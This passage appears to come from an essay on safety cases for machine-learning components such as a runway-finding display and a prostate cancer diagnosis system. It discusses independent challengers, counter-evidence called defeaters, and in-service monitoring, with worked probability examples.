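The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had a reason to expect a favourable answer, and so do others who write safety cases. A manufacturer writes one because it wants approval, often after spending years on the product. The usual definition of a safety case reinforces this expectation. Hawkins and colleagues adopt one that calls for a "compelling" case "that a system is safe", which encourages writers to collect supporting evidence and leave out whatever does not fit. This is easy to do with a neural network, because they can report the metric, test set or weather conditions that give the best results.

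One remedy is to have someone else challenge the argument. Formal independence is not enough, since the Review records that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser on the flawed Nimrod safety case. The challenger also needs enough time, access to the system and the power to delay approval.

To test the runway finder, a challenger could fly to ten airports that the manufacturer has never filmed. If the network fails at one airport in five, these flights have an 89% chance of exposing a failure. If it fails at one in a hundred, the chance is only 10%. Ten flights are therefore likely to reveal a common fault that the manufacturer has overlooked, but they cannot show that rare faults are absent.

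Another remedy is to include counter-evidence in the argument. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". General Electric's study cites work by Späth and colleagues (2025), who used defeaters to examine arguments about three learned systems. For example, the river with two bridges that Daedalean's system tracked would be a defeater for the claim that the runway finder shows only real runways. The manufacturer would have to show that it has fixed the problem, restrict where pilots use the display, or leave the doubt open for the regulator to judge.

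This method works only for doubts that somebody has thought of, and a team can fill the list with easy ones. It is more useful when challengers can add their own doubts and the manufacturer is not allowed to delete them.

The third remedy is to keep testing the argument after the system enters service. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the component's performance and reviewing more widely whether its safety requirements are still appropriate. Both may be necessary. In one hospital project, a new hazard emerged during the deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The system could detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Measuring diagnostic accuracy alone would not have revealed this, and the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

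Updates to a safety case must be able to weaken its claims as well as strengthen them. Suppose the runway finder's safety case claims at most one undetected wrong display in 100,000 hours, and pilots report three in the first 20,000. If the claim were true, three or more would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Before the first flight, the manufacturer should decide how many reports would require it to withdraw the display from service, because after the third report it will have a strong commercial reason to dismiss them.
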